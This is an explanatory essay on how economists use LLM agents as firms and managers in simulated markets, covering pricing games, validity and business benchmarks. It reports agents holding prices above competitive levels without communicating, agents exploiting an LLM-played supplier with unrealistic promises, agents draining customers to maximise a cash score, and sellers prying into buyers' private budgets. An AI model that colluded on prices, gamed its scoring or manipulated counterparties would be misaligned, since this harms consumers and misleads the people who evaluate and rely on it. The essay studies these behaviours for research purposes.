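# LLM Agents as Firms and Managers in Simulated Markets: What the Experiments Can and Cannot Show

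## What these experiments are, and what the model can stand in for

An LLM market experiment is a simulation of a market in which large language models make the decisions of firms, traders or managers. Economists, management scholars and computer scientists use these experiments to study pricing, bargaining, hiring and strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studies two LLM agents that set prices for rival firms. In each round, each agent set a price, a demand formula converted the two prices into sales, and each agent then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages, but they settled on prices above the competitive level.

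A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train first to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing, and then to answer instructions in ways that people find satisfactory. The text it receives is called the prompt. In the pricing experiment, the prompt contains the goal of maximising the firm's long-run profit, the cost of making one unit, the record of the last 100 rounds, and instructions for formatting the answer. An LLM keeps no memory between calls, so the experimenters ask it to write down its "plans and insights" every round, and their software pastes those notes into the next prompt. An LLM agent is a model running in a loop like this, in which it receives information, chooses an action and carries notes forward. A run is one complete play of the simulation, here 300 rounds. LLMs generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same starting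 point usually differ.

High prices in such a run can be evidence about human managers, about pricing software, or about neither, depending on what the agents stand in for. Researchers have several answers to that question because the method developed from more than one earlier approach.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers were running artificial markets with human traders long before they used programs. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) describes trading games he ran during class periods. Each buyer had a private card showing the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller had one showing the least she could accept. Traders called out offers, and those who made a deal left the market until the next period, when everyone started again with the same card. Because Smith had written the cards, he knew the supply and demand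 curves and could calculate the price where they crossed. In his first test that price was $2.00. The average deal rose from $1.80 in the first period to $1.86, then $2.02, then $2.03 in each of the last two. Over the same periods, the typical distance of a deal from the predicted price fell from 11.8% of that price to 3.5%.

The numbers on the cards did not guarantee this outcome. Smith pointed out that every buyer could have traded with a seller holding the same number, in which case everyone would have traded, at prices all over the range. The convergence was therefore a finding about how people trade under particular rules. Designers of LLM markets still use his basic method, in which the experimenter sets, and therefore knows, the costs and values.

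Another line of work used no human participants. Cyert, Feigenbaum and March (1959), in *Models in a behavioral theory of the firm*, wrote a market with two firms as a computer program to capture how businesses decide how much to produce and what to charge. Cyert and March included a model of this kind in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. Augier and Prietula (2007), in *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model*, call that model arguably the first computational model to build organisational ideas into a substantial theory. They found that its flow charts and code included organisational memory, routines, and targets that a firm adjusts as it learns. Prietula and Watson (2000), in *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, reran the model and found it consistent with five of eight stylised facts, the broad regularities that a good model ought to reproduce.

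Agent-based simulation extended the idea to whole populations of rule-following actors, and *Diagon* (2026) traces the development from those simulations to language models in economic roles first designed for human subjects. Mainstream economists mostly avoided the rule-based version. They objected that the researcher writes the rules and then reports what the rules do, so the results don't independently test the researcher's assumptions.

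### Homo silicus

John Horton, an economist at MIT, proposed in 2023 that LLMs offered a way round this objection. In the revised version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) compare LLMs to *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues his goals with perfect consistency. Economists give *Homo economicus* money, information and preferences, and deduce what he will do. A researcher can give an LLM the same endowments in plain language and run the scenario instead of deducing the answer. Horton, Filippas and Manning call this simulated person *Homo silicus*.

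Researchers expect some human behaviour to show up in the model's answers because its training text contains people haggling, reviewing purchases and explaining why they turned down a job. The text also contains much of the published social science about such behaviour.

One of Horton and colleagues' five demonstrations uses dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to divide money. The player might choose between taking 600 and leaving the other 400, or taking 300 and leaving the other 700. Without further instruction, the models' choices were quite different from those of the human subjects in the original 2002 study, and from one another's. Llama-3-70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek tended to choose the larger total. When the prompt named a single goal (fairness, the total, or one's own payoff), the agents followed it almost perfectly.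 Horton and colleagues then mixed the three types in the proportions that best reproduced the human choices. For GPT-4o, the mixture was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10% with fairness. On a set of two-stage games not used in the fitting, the mixtures reduced the mean squared error to 0.094, from 0.182 for agents without a type.

This is real progress on prediction, and it's also a short step, since both sets of games come from the same 2002 study and turn on the same motives. A pricing manager's week involves a good deal more than that. The three economists themselves hold that results from simulated people still need confirmation from actual ones. (They also disclose a financial interest in the company behind the simulation software they recommend.)

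### What an LLM adds to a rule, and what it costs

The authors of the 2002 study summarised their human subjects with a formula, which makes a convenient example of a rule-based agent. The deciding player, B, values a division of money between A and B at

U = (ρr + σs) × A's payoff + (1 − ρr − σs) × B's payoff

where r is 1 if B gets at least as much as A and 0 otherwise, s is 1 if B gets no more than A and 0 otherwise, and ρ and σ are weights estimated from the human choices. Suppose ρ is 0.4 and σ is 0. Then the division that gives A 400 and B 600 is worth 520 to B, the one that gives A 700 and B 300 is worth 300, and B takes the first. Anybody with a pencil can check this.

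But the formula has no place for a third player, and it cannot account for half the players being friends unless someone adds a term and estimates everything again. With an LLM agent, the experimenter can make either change by rewriting a sentence of the prompt. The agent may then do things that no one programmed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points to forms of planning, memory use and social interaction that would be hard to specify in advance for conventional agents. Horton and colleagues see another advantage when policy changes. Rule-based agents keep applying their old rules, a weakness identified by the Lucas critique, whereas an LLM agent can at least reason about the new situation.

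The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody can derive the behaviour. Reading the dictator-game prompt would not have revealed that one model would be selfish and three others would not. The Cyert–March program could also surprise its makers, but they could trace any surprise back through its flow chart. An LLM has no flow chart, and its good performance is a poor guide to what the model has learned. Horton and colleagues discuss a language model trained on New York taxi rides that predicted routes with high accuracy. The street map implied by its predictions left out some streets and invented others, and the model did much worse once the researchers introduced detours. A simulated firm that prices sensibly in familiar conditions could fail in the same way when a new competitor enters.

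Researchers can ask the agent for its reasons. Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues (2024), in *Theorizing with Large Language Models*, count this among the main advantages over older simulations. But the stated reason is itself generated text, and researchers need a separate experiment to test whether it had anything to do with the action.

### Three things the agent may stand in for

Using an LLM agent as a human proxy means claiming that people in the same position would act as it did. The claim is about a specific group of human decision-makers, such as the managers who set prices in supermarket chains, so the evidence has to come from that group. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of standards for simulated societies, accepts a claim that LLM behaviour replicates, explains or departs from human social behaviour only if researchers have compared it directly with real-world data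 or established empirical benchmarks. Practice varies among the studies listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). One compares its simulations with human results only qualitatively, while another simulated 70 preregistered survey experiments.

Proxy claims about whole firms are harder to support, since a firm's decision is seldom one person's. In *Simulating Organized Group Behavior*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) show roughly what evidence such claims need. They collected 8,052 real decisions by 44 organisations from Wikipedia and the technology news site TechCrunch, used the earlier 70% to build their predictors and tried to predict the rest. A second model graded each prediction 100 if it agreed with what the organisation did, 0 if it contradicted it and 50 if it did neither. An LLM that was given only the situation averaged 61.5 on the Wikipedia decisions,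 not far above the neutral mark. Adding decision rules drawn from each organisation's own history raised the average to 68.7. Scores for recent decisions by technology companies were higher, at 78.5 and 85.7 respectively. The predictor was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so these figures are not an upper limit. They do suggest that telling a model to act as a particular company works poorly unless the model also has the company's record.

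An LLM agent can also be studied in its own right, as a decision-maker to which a firm delegates. Firms have begun to hand decisions to such systems (Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI tools for pricing). The claim is then about AI systems, so human data have no bearing on whether it is true. The population is the combinations of model, prompt and memory that firms use or might soon use. Supporting the claim requires evidence of the same behaviour across models and across instructions a firm would plausibly write, in markets that resemble the firm's own, and ideally records from systems in actual use. Fish and colleagues explicitly contrast Horton's simulated people with their own subjects, which they treat as a new kind of economic agent. Horton and colleagues make the same distinction but set aside the study of LLMs for their own sake. Citing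 the two papers together as evidence that "LLMs behave like managers" conflates two kinds of claim that both groups of researchers keep separate.

The remaining use is to build theory. The researcher claims only that a certain mechanism could produce a certain outcome and deserves a test. The claim is not about a specific population until a later study examines people or firms. Tranchero and colleagues, who work on business strategy, illustrate the approach with the tendency to search where data already exist. They state firmly that simulated results are exploratory insights and cannot falsify a theory. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) goes further and treats explanation, theory and hypotheses as the primary goal of LLM social simulation in general.

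Horton and colleagues give the example of large firms paying more than small ones for apparently similar workers, which economists would like to explain. Suppose a simulated job seeker, choosing between a start-up and a large company, repeatedly mentions the risk of layoffs and the speed of promotion. Economists then have a mechanism to look for and an idea of what to measure. At this stage, researchers should show that the pattern persists when they change the wording and the model, and that it disappears when they remove the supposed cause. This is less evidence than the other uses require, which tempts researchers to call a simulation exploratory in the methods section and then advise managers in the discussion. Doing so changes the claim without adding any evidence.

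Take an imaginary finding, "the agents kept prices high", and put it through each use.

| The agents stand in for | What the finding would mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human pricing managers | Managers in this market would avoid undercutting one another | Real managers in the same market cut their prices |
| AI systems that set prices for firms | Firms that delegate pricing to such agents will tend to charge more | The agents cut prices under the instructions and conditions that firms actually use |
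| A theory under construction | Some feature of the market, perhaps that each firm sees its rival's price at once, may keep prices up without any agreement | Prices stay high in the simulation without that feature, or a study of people or firms finds no such effect |

If a laboratory gave forty human pricing managers the same market and they fell into a price war, that would be strong evidence against the proxy claim. The claim about AI systems would be unaffected, and a competition authority should probably worry more than before, because delegating pricing to them would lead to higher prices than competition between human managers would. A theorist would have to explain what the agents responded to that the managers ignored.

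### Construct, internal and external validity

Social scientists judge experiments by three kinds of validity, and all of them apply here.

A simulation has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, tested this in a simulated market for hotel rooms, where LLM buyers negotiated with LLM sellers whose prompt described them as self-interested. If the description worked, a stronger instruction to pursue profit should have raised profit. Average profit instead fell from 57.5 to 33.8, even though the sellers pried into buyers' budgets and other private limits more often. The check covered only three buyer profiles with two conversations each, and Zhu and Chang rightly call it inconclusive, but it still leaves no basis for describing those sellers as profit-maximisers. Claims of collusion need the same care. An agent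 may keep its price high because it expects a rival to retaliate against a cut, or because it never tried a lower price, and the price record can look identical in both cases. Only the first case resembles what economists mean by collusion.

An experiment has internal validity if the change the experimenter made caused the difference in outcomes. In the same hotel market, Zhu and Chang tested whether two platform rules improved welfare, meaning the combined gain of buyer and seller. One rule blocked questions about the buyer's budget and other private limits, and the other stopped sellers from forcing optional extras into the basic package. Their first version showed gains of 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, starting with the smallest. But sellers under the rules also filled in a different offer form, and their buyers could pick extras one by one, while buyers without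 the rules had to take or refuse a whole bundle. When everyone had the same form and the same way of choosing, the effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, which removed 92% of the apparent benefit for the smallest model. Only the negative effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Prompts create a subtler version of this problem, because a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Horton and colleagues had 43 models hire a dishwasher, choosing between an applicant with a year's experience and one with none. A minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the hired applicant's pay by about $1.31 and experience by about one month. When the prompt also stated that the typical wage was $12, the same minimum raised pay by $1.98 and experience by about three months. Without that line, the models seem to have inferred the typical wage from what the applicants asked for, which the minimum wage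 had changed. Horton and colleagues classify this as a matter of external validity, because a human employer would also have to guess. That defence works if the model guesses as an employer would, which is a proxy claim and needs human data. For someone who wants to isolate the effect of the minimum wage, this is a problem of internal validity, because the inferred typical wage changed along with the minimum.

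External validity is whether the result holds for other people, models, firms or markets. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) observes that studies of LLM agents in markets often use only two agents and a fixed protocol for their interaction. With two firms, each agent has one rival to watch and knows who undercut it. A hotel in a large city has dozens of rivals, some of them new this year, and its manager can overrule the pricing software on a busy weekend. What the result must generalise to also depends on the claim. A finding about human managers has to hold for managers elsewhere, while a finding about delegated pricing has to hold for the next model release. In 1962, Smith presented his classroom markets as simulations of "certain key features" of organised markets and of no particular exchange. He warned that he had held supply and demand constant over several periods so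 that prices had time to settle, and that real markets were unlikely to meet this condition.

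## Building the market and a benchmark to measure against

An experimenter can build a simple market from a handful of numbers, calculate what well-informed firms would do there, and compare the LLM agents' decisions with that benchmark. But such a market leaves out much of what makes business difficult. A more realistic one can include suppliers, late deliveries and customers who leave without explanation, but the experimenter then has to give up the calculated benchmark. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) calls this tension between realism and ease of evaluation the central one in business simulation.

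### A pricing game with a calculable answer

The pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues uses the small kind of market. They took it from earlier work by Calvano and colleagues, who had used it to study Q-learning, a simpler kind of program that learns prices by trial and error. Two firms sell similar products, and each unit costs 1 to make. It helps to imagine 100 customers per round, each of whom buys from firm 1, buys from firm 2 or buys nothing. Firm 1's sales are

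q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. This is a logit demand formula, a standard tool for modelling how people choose among a few options. Each option gets a weight, and customers divide themselves in proportion to the weights. The 2 is the appeal of each product before anyone looks at the price (economists write it as a). Buying nothing, the "outside option", has an appeal of 0 and therefore a weight of e⁰, or 1. The 0.25 is μ, which measures how different the two products seem to customers. When μ is small, a small price gap moves many customers. Here, a price cut of 0.25 multiplies a product's weight by about 2.7. A firm's profit is (p − 1) × q.

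The Nash price is the price at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. To find it, weigh the two effects of a small price rise. The firm earns a little more on each of its q sales, but it also loses sales, at a rate of q(1 − s)/μ per unit of price, where s is the firm's share of the 100 customers. At the best price the gain equals the loss:

q = (p − 1) × q(1 − s)/μ, which rearranges to p = 1 + μ/(1 − s)

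The share s depends on the prices, so the equation is solved by repeated substitution. If both firms charge 1.50, each has a share of 0.468, and the right-hand side comes to 1.470. Substituting 1.470 gives 1.473, which gives 1.473 again when substituted. At that price each firm earns 22.29.

The monopoly price maximises the two firms' joint profit. A single owner of both firms would lose sales only when customers stopped buying altogether, not when they switched between firms. The condition therefore becomes p = 1 + μ/s₀, where s₀ is the share of customers who buy nothing. It holds at a price of about 1.925, where each firm earns 33.75 and about 27 of the 100 customers buy nothing, compared with about 6 at the Nash price.

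| Prices | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.473 (Nash) | 47.1 | 22.29 |
| Both 1.70 | 43.5 | 30.42 |
| Both 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.75 |
| One at 1.70, the other at 1.925 | 58.6 and 23.8 | 40.99 and 22.02 |

The last row shows why high prices are hard to keep. A firm that cuts to 1.70 while its rival stays at 1.925 earns 40.99 instead of 33.75, and the rival earns slightly less than it would under full competition. The most profitable cut, to about 1.66, earns 41.17.

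But the game lasts many rounds, so the rival can respond. Suppose it answers any price cut by charging the Nash price from then on. The firm that cut its price gains 7.42 once and loses 11.46 in every later round. The cut is profitable only if the firm values each round's profit at less than about 39% of the previous round's, so a patient firm does better by keeping its price high. The Nash price is therefore where competition would settle if every round stood alone, and an agent that charges more in a long game is not necessarily making a mistake.

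Economists often put profits from such a game on a common scale, the profit index Δ:

Δ = (π − π_Nash) / (π_Monopoly − π_Nash)

Here π is the profit a firm earned, usually averaged over the firms and the last rounds of a run. Nash profit scores 0 and monopoly profit scores 1. If both firms charge 1.70, then Δ = (30.42 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.71. The index lets us compare markets with different costs and currencies, but it hides prices and differences between firms' profits. A price of 1.70 is only halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price, yet it brings in 71% of the extra profit because profit changes little near its peak. Two firms that both charge 2.14, which is above the monopoly price, also score about 0.71, but their customers are much worse off. Some of Fish and colleagues' agents did price above the monopoly level. When one firm undercuts the other, as in the last row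 of the table, the average profit gives a Δ of 0.80, which makes the market look more collusive than one where both firms charge 1.70. A paper that reports an average Δ should therefore also report each firm's price and profit.

Fish and colleagues did not give their agents the demand formula, so the agents had to infer it from a record of past rounds, with every figure rounded to two decimal places. The prompt also discouraged prices above a ceiling of 2.34 times the monopoly price. Because a language model may treat "1.47" and "14.70" differently, Fish and colleagues ran the same market in three currency units, multiplying every cost and price by 1, 3.2 or 10, then dividing the results by the same factor. They also tested candidate models by having each set prices for a single firm with no rival, a problem with one right answer (about 1.80 under the formula above), and chose the model that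 did best. This was sensible because a model that cannot find the best price when alone could charge too much against a rival simply by mistake.

### A simulated company

Researchers at Princeton University built CEO-Bench (2026), in which an LLM agent runs a fictional subscription software company for 500 simulated days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, a news report on the first results, describes the setup. The company begins with $1 million and no customers. The agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, and it writes its own code to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add computing capacity and negotiate with large clients. The score is the cash left at the end, and the run stops if the balance drops below zero.

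The company's potential customers fall into 26 groups. Each customer has a budget and a private standard of quality that rises with the price, and cancels at the next billing date if no plan meets that standard. The agent has to infer these preferences from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. The company spends money well before it earns it back. In the best later run by Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before the company started to grow.

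No formula gives the right way to run this company, so the researchers used two benchmarks instead. The first is a fixed rule that makes no calls to a language model. It sets prices once, spends its advertising budget on a single customer group, and adjusts capacity to recent use. It finished with $15.76 million. The second is a rough ceiling of $2.2 billion on what anyone could earn. The researchers calculated it by assuming that the company wins and keeps every customer group at the highest price each would pay, subtracting the costs, and multiplying the remainder by 0.49 to allow for friction. The 0.49 is a judgement, and the ceiling can show only that there is a lot of room left, so it is not a substitute for the monopoly price used as a benchmark in the small game.

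The researchers ran each model three times and ranked it by its best run. The published results have changed since June 2026:

| | Best run, June version | Best run, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.31 million |
| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |
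| Place of the fixed rule | fourth | first |

The fixed rule rose from fourth place in the June version to first in the later one, although its earnings did not increase. A reader could therefore fairly conclude from the June version that the best models outperform a simple rule, and from the later version that no model does.

The rule's result is identical in both versions, so the simulated economy probably did not change much. But the rule never negotiates, posts, offers discounts or buys market research, so its result would not reflect changes to those parts. The cause is more likely how the researchers ran the models, or luck. The Decoder notes that in June one Fable 5 run ended early because the model refused to continue, and that in the other two some requests went to Opus 4.8. The harness, the software around the model, also matters a great deal. In the later version, it clears the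 agent's history at the start of each simulated week and leaves only its instructions and a notes file. When the researchers moved models into commercial coding assistants, the agents acted less often and earned less in both versions of the study.

The ranking uses only the best of each model's three runs, so luck can affect it a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol came second among the models with $11.31 million, but its other two companies went bankrupt around day 190. If those count as zero, its average is about $3.8 million. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it didn't come close to recovering its starting money in any run. A firm deciding whether to delegate to one of these systems would care about the bad runs at least as much as the good one.

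The comparison with the rule favors the rule. The researchers tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulation's chance events) that they used to test the models, and they reported the best. They also used the simulator's own table to have the rule advertise on the most effective channel for its customer group, while an agent has to discover that channel from sales data. The result shows that a simple policy can earn $15.76 million in this simulation, but it is no evidence that a manager with a simple policy, who started out knowing no more than the agents did, would have beaten the models.

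Final cash is also an odd measure of a chief executive's performance. In its best later run, GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420 and still placed second among the models. Opus 4.8 reached zero customers in the middle of the simulation in both versions. Taking the money out of a company that will cease to exist on day 500 is rational under the rules, but a board of directors would hardly consider it running the company. The experimenter could reduce this construct validity problem by giving the remaining customers a value in the final score.

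CEO-Bench has no rival firm either. Its "competitor" is a series of events that raise customers' expectations of quality, partly in response to the agent's own improvements. The simulation can test whether an agent copes with these rising expectations, but not whether agents undercut one another, because that requires at least two firms that set prices.

### Newer models and shared markets

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) brings back rival firms. Eight firms start from identical positions and compete for 500 simulated days, choosing prices, stock, marketing, research and capacity once a week. Customers are divided among them by a logit formula with an outside option, as in the small pricing game. But because the firms also have inventories, delayed research projects and limited cash, nobody can work out the Nash price by hand.

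Yan and colleagues use a replacement test instead of a calculated answer. They run the market with an LLM agent in charge of one firm, then run it again with a fixed rule in place of that agent. They keep the other seven agents and the random seed the same, and the agents can adapt in each run. The difference between the runs measures what the agent gained for its own firm and how it affected the others.

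In the September 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average gain of $116,940 over the firm's starting value of $516,000. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with $98,440 and Qwen 3.8 Max with $8,040. The fixed rule lost $47,300 on average but came fourth of nine, ahead of the other five LLM agents. The replacement test shows how the top two agents affected their rivals, which the ranking does not. When Sol ran the firm instead of the rule, the firm's result rose by $131,550 on average, but the combined result of its seven rivals fell by $221,220. When Astra replaced the rule, the firm's result rose by $116,360 and its rivals' combined result rose by $350,330. The records suggest that Sol took more customers from the other firms, and that Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue.

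These averages come from only three random seeds, and Sol's effect on the market as a whole was positive in one of them. Only four of the 56 effects of one agent on another were reasonably stable. Yan and colleagues present their explanations as hypotheses, and the data support little more than that. Even so, the design can show, as a single-firm simulation cannot, that an agent's profit in a shared market partly depends on who else is in it. A result like "Astra earns more than Sol" therefore applies to the particular group of competitors in which it was measured.

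The other recent simulations don't settle whether models beat fixed rules. Pan and colleagues had 15 models run a cross-border trading shop, using supplier listings from the wholesale site Alibaba.com. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of all runs lost money. The best fixed strategy earned more than twice as much as the best model did on average. This comparison is fairer to the models than the one in CEO-Bench, since Pan and colleagues built their strategies using only information that the agents could also obtain. But the winning strategy was more complex than a rule of thumb. It estimated demand statistically, updated those estimates from sales and stock levels, and used them to coordinate pricing, advertising and reordering. The "fixed rules" in these studies range from a price list to competent business software, so readers need to know how a set of rules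 was designed to interpret a model's performance against it.

### Scripted and LLM-played counterparties

If a simulated market includes suppliers or large clients, the designer can write rules for how they behave or have another language model play them. The two choices create different problems.

A supplier played by a language model can respond to anything the agent writes, which makes the negotiation livelier, but it may also respond to things that no real supplier would accept. According to The Decoder, the Princeton researchers chose fixed rules for CEO-Bench because they saw this weakness in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business where an LLM-played supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic verbal promises. An agent that earns money this way has exploited a weakness in the supplier's model, so its profit is not evidence of commercial skill. The same offer can also get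 a discount in one run and a refusal in the next, so the experimenter needs many more runs to tell a good negotiator from a lucky one. And when the experimenter replaces the supplier's model with a newer release, old and new results no longer come from the same market.

Scripted counterparties don't have these problems, but an agent can learn the script. Large clients in CEO-Bench bargain by a formula that starts at some fraction of the most they would pay and closes part of the remaining gap in each round. If a client's limit were 100, its first offer 60 and the gap halved each time, the offers would run 60, 80, 90, 95. An agent that noticed the pattern could keep refusing until shortly before the client's patience ran out. In the June results, GPT-5.5 searched the records of past negotiations for hidden customer preferences. A good sales director would do that too, but real clients differ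 in ways that no formula captures, and some notice when a supplier is stalling. The profit figure can't show how well the agent would do with clients who behaved differently.

Scripted parties can still be difficult opponents. *YC-Bench* (2026) gives an agent $200,000 to run a simulated start-up for a year, managing employees and a growing payroll and choosing contracts from clients who follow rules. Some clients are adversarial, and failure to spot them accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Only three of the 12 models, each run on three random seeds, consistently finished with more than their starting money. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, while GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at about one-eleventh of the computing cost. The best predictor of success was how much an agent used its scratchpad, the only place where information survived after the earlier conversation dropped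 out of its context. A low score in a simulation like this may therefore reflect poor note-taking as much as poor business judgement.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its agent runs up to four online shops for a simulated year and bargains with suppliers by message. Fixed rules determine the suppliers' prices, concessions, acceptances and refusals, and a language model only puts these decisions into words. The conversation is natural, but the agent cannot persuade a supplier to go below the price the rules allow. About a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent, also according to fixed rules.

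The main benefit is that the experimenters can measure learning. Fan and colleagues looked at 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining the price down as the year went on. If the suppliers had been moody language models, nobody could have said whether a flat price came from the agent or from the supplier. The separate scores are informative too. GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425 on average, the best result, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud, while Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud and made only a middling profit. (Fan and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose own Qwen model they report as the best of the open-weight models, those that anyone can download.)

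The hybrid design removes a large source of noise, the supplier's decisions, but a comparison between two agents still needs repeated runs. The agent is itself a language model whose choices vary from run to run, and the wording of the supplier messages it reads also varies. The claim that any difference in outcome is due entirely to the agent's policy therefore goes too far.

A designer can also check whether the market rewards the right behaviour. Pan and colleagues tested whether better business conduct led to better results by comparing the intended use of each mechanism in their market with its neglect and misuse. An experimenter should check this before claiming that the top-scoring agent is good at customer service, because the market may not penalize agents that ignore it.

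### What the designs leave out

Each of these markets omits something a real firm would face, and an omission can change the benchmark as well as the agents' behaviour. The clearest example is the entry of new firms. In the pricing game, two firms at the monopoly price each earn about 50% more than they would under competition, which would attract a third firm in most industries. Under the same equations, adding a third identical firm lowers the Nash price from 1.473 to about 1.370 and each firm's Nash profit from 22.29 to about 12.0. A finding that two agents hold prices at 1.90 for 300 rounds therefore rests on the assumption that no other firm enters during that time. CEO Arena has more firms and lets them go bankrupt, but no new firms replace them.

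The pricing game also has no competition authority, so an agent in it has no reason to fear a fine. In *Business Arena*, the shop needs approvals before it can enter a market and pays substantial fines for trading without them. These rules cover routine legal compliance but not the prospect of an investigation into how a firm sets its prices, the legal risk that matters most for claims about collusion.

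CEO-Bench leaves out fundraising, compliance and security, and Yan and colleagues say their simulation lacks financing, labour markets, regulation and direct communication between agents, among other things. A young software company that has spent a third of its cash on growth would normally be talking to investors, and one that was a few thousand dollars short would ask its bank for credit. In CEO-Bench, a company with that shortfall goes bankrupt. Some of the bankruptcies reflect bad management, but others may have happened because the company had no way to raise or borrow money.

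Staff are largely missing too. CEO-Bench treats support and engineering as budgets, so spending more resolves more tickets, and the agent has no one to hire or persuade. YC-Bench does include employees and a payroll. Leaving staff out may not matter much to a firm that wants software to set its prices, but it matters far more for claims about human managers, who spend much of their day dealing with other people.

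## Writing the agent's instructions and testing why it acts

Two experimenters can use the same demand formula and model and still get different prices if their prompts differ. A human participant can draw on years of working and shopping, while an LLM agent begins every round with only its training and the prompt. The whole prompt is therefore part of the treatment, including lines the experimenter added only to make the answers easier to process.

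### What the agent receives

The prompt that Fish and colleagues wrote opens by telling the model that its "TOP PRIORITY" is to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) specified how much future profit should count by giving each agent a discount factor, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next round. They used the same market as Fish and colleagues, where the Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Two agents with a factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, while two with a factor of 0, which makes future profit worthless, settled at 1.47. Changing this one number in the goal moved the average price almost three-quarters of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

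After the goal, the instructions give facts about the market. Fish and colleagues state the unit cost and present their price ceiling as the most that any customer would pay, about 4.50 when the unit cost is 1. The cost and the ceiling are the only prices an agent sees before the first round, so the ceiling could pull early prices upward. Running the market with several ceilings would show whether it does. The prompt leaves out what the product is and whether the rival is a person or a program, so the model has to make its own assumptions about both.

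The agent also receives a history that can include its rival's past prices. When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. They attribute the fall to unequal access to data. But they did not test a pair in which neither agent saw the other's past prices, so the price may have fallen because one agent had less information, rather than because the two agents had unequal information.

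The form of the history may matter as much as its content. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which every customer buys from the cheaper firm, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Some agents saw the raw record of past rounds, including the rival's prices, and named one price per round. They could keep prices well above cost. Other agents saw a summary of their own past profits and, once every 25 rounds, gave a probability for each possible price, which software used to draw the actual prices. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. Because the versions differ in the history, the form of the answer, the interval between decisions and the wording of the prompt, we cannot tell which difference mattered. The results do show, as Bichler and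 colleagues conclude, that a regulator who knows only the model and the prompt cannot predict the price.

The agent's own notes are part of the treatment too. Fish and colleagues tested them with a single firm that had no rival, running each version 12 times. All 12 runs found the best price when the agent kept both its "plans" and its "insights". All 12 also found it without the insights, and 11 did without the plans, but only six did when the software deleted both between rounds. The test shows that notes help an agent find a good price when it has no rival, but not how they affect prices between rivals.

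Finally, the prompt tells the agent how to answer. In Fish and colleagues' template, the model first writes its observations, then new plans and insights, and then the price. A language model produces text in order, so asking it to write its reasons first can change the price it sets. For this reason, in the test of the notes, Fish and colleagues asked every agent to write both plans and insights, even when the software was about to delete them, so that all agents had the same opportunity to reason before answering.

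In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann ran a two-firm pricing game in English and in Portuguese, with a Brazilian model and a Google model, and found that the language of the instructions influenced the outcome.

### Two prompts in the same market

The two prompts in Fish and colleagues' main experiment differed only at the end of the opening paragraph. Both stated the long-run profit goal and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The profit prompt (P1 in the paper) repeated the goal and added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt (P2) suggested that exploring could include "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also told the agent to settle on a strategy only when confident that it was the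 most profitable. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

For each prompt, they completed 21 runs of 300 rounds with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, giving both firms the same prompt. They measured prices and profits over the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.689, a little under halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The average profit per firm was 28.62, which is 55% of the way from the Nash profit (22.29) to the monopoly profit (33.75). With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and in some runs exceeded the monopoly price, while profits came close to the monopoly level. The difference in prices was far too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.00001). The difference in profits was less certain (p < 0.05), partly because a firm that charges more than the monopoly price loses some of the profit it gained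 by raising its price.

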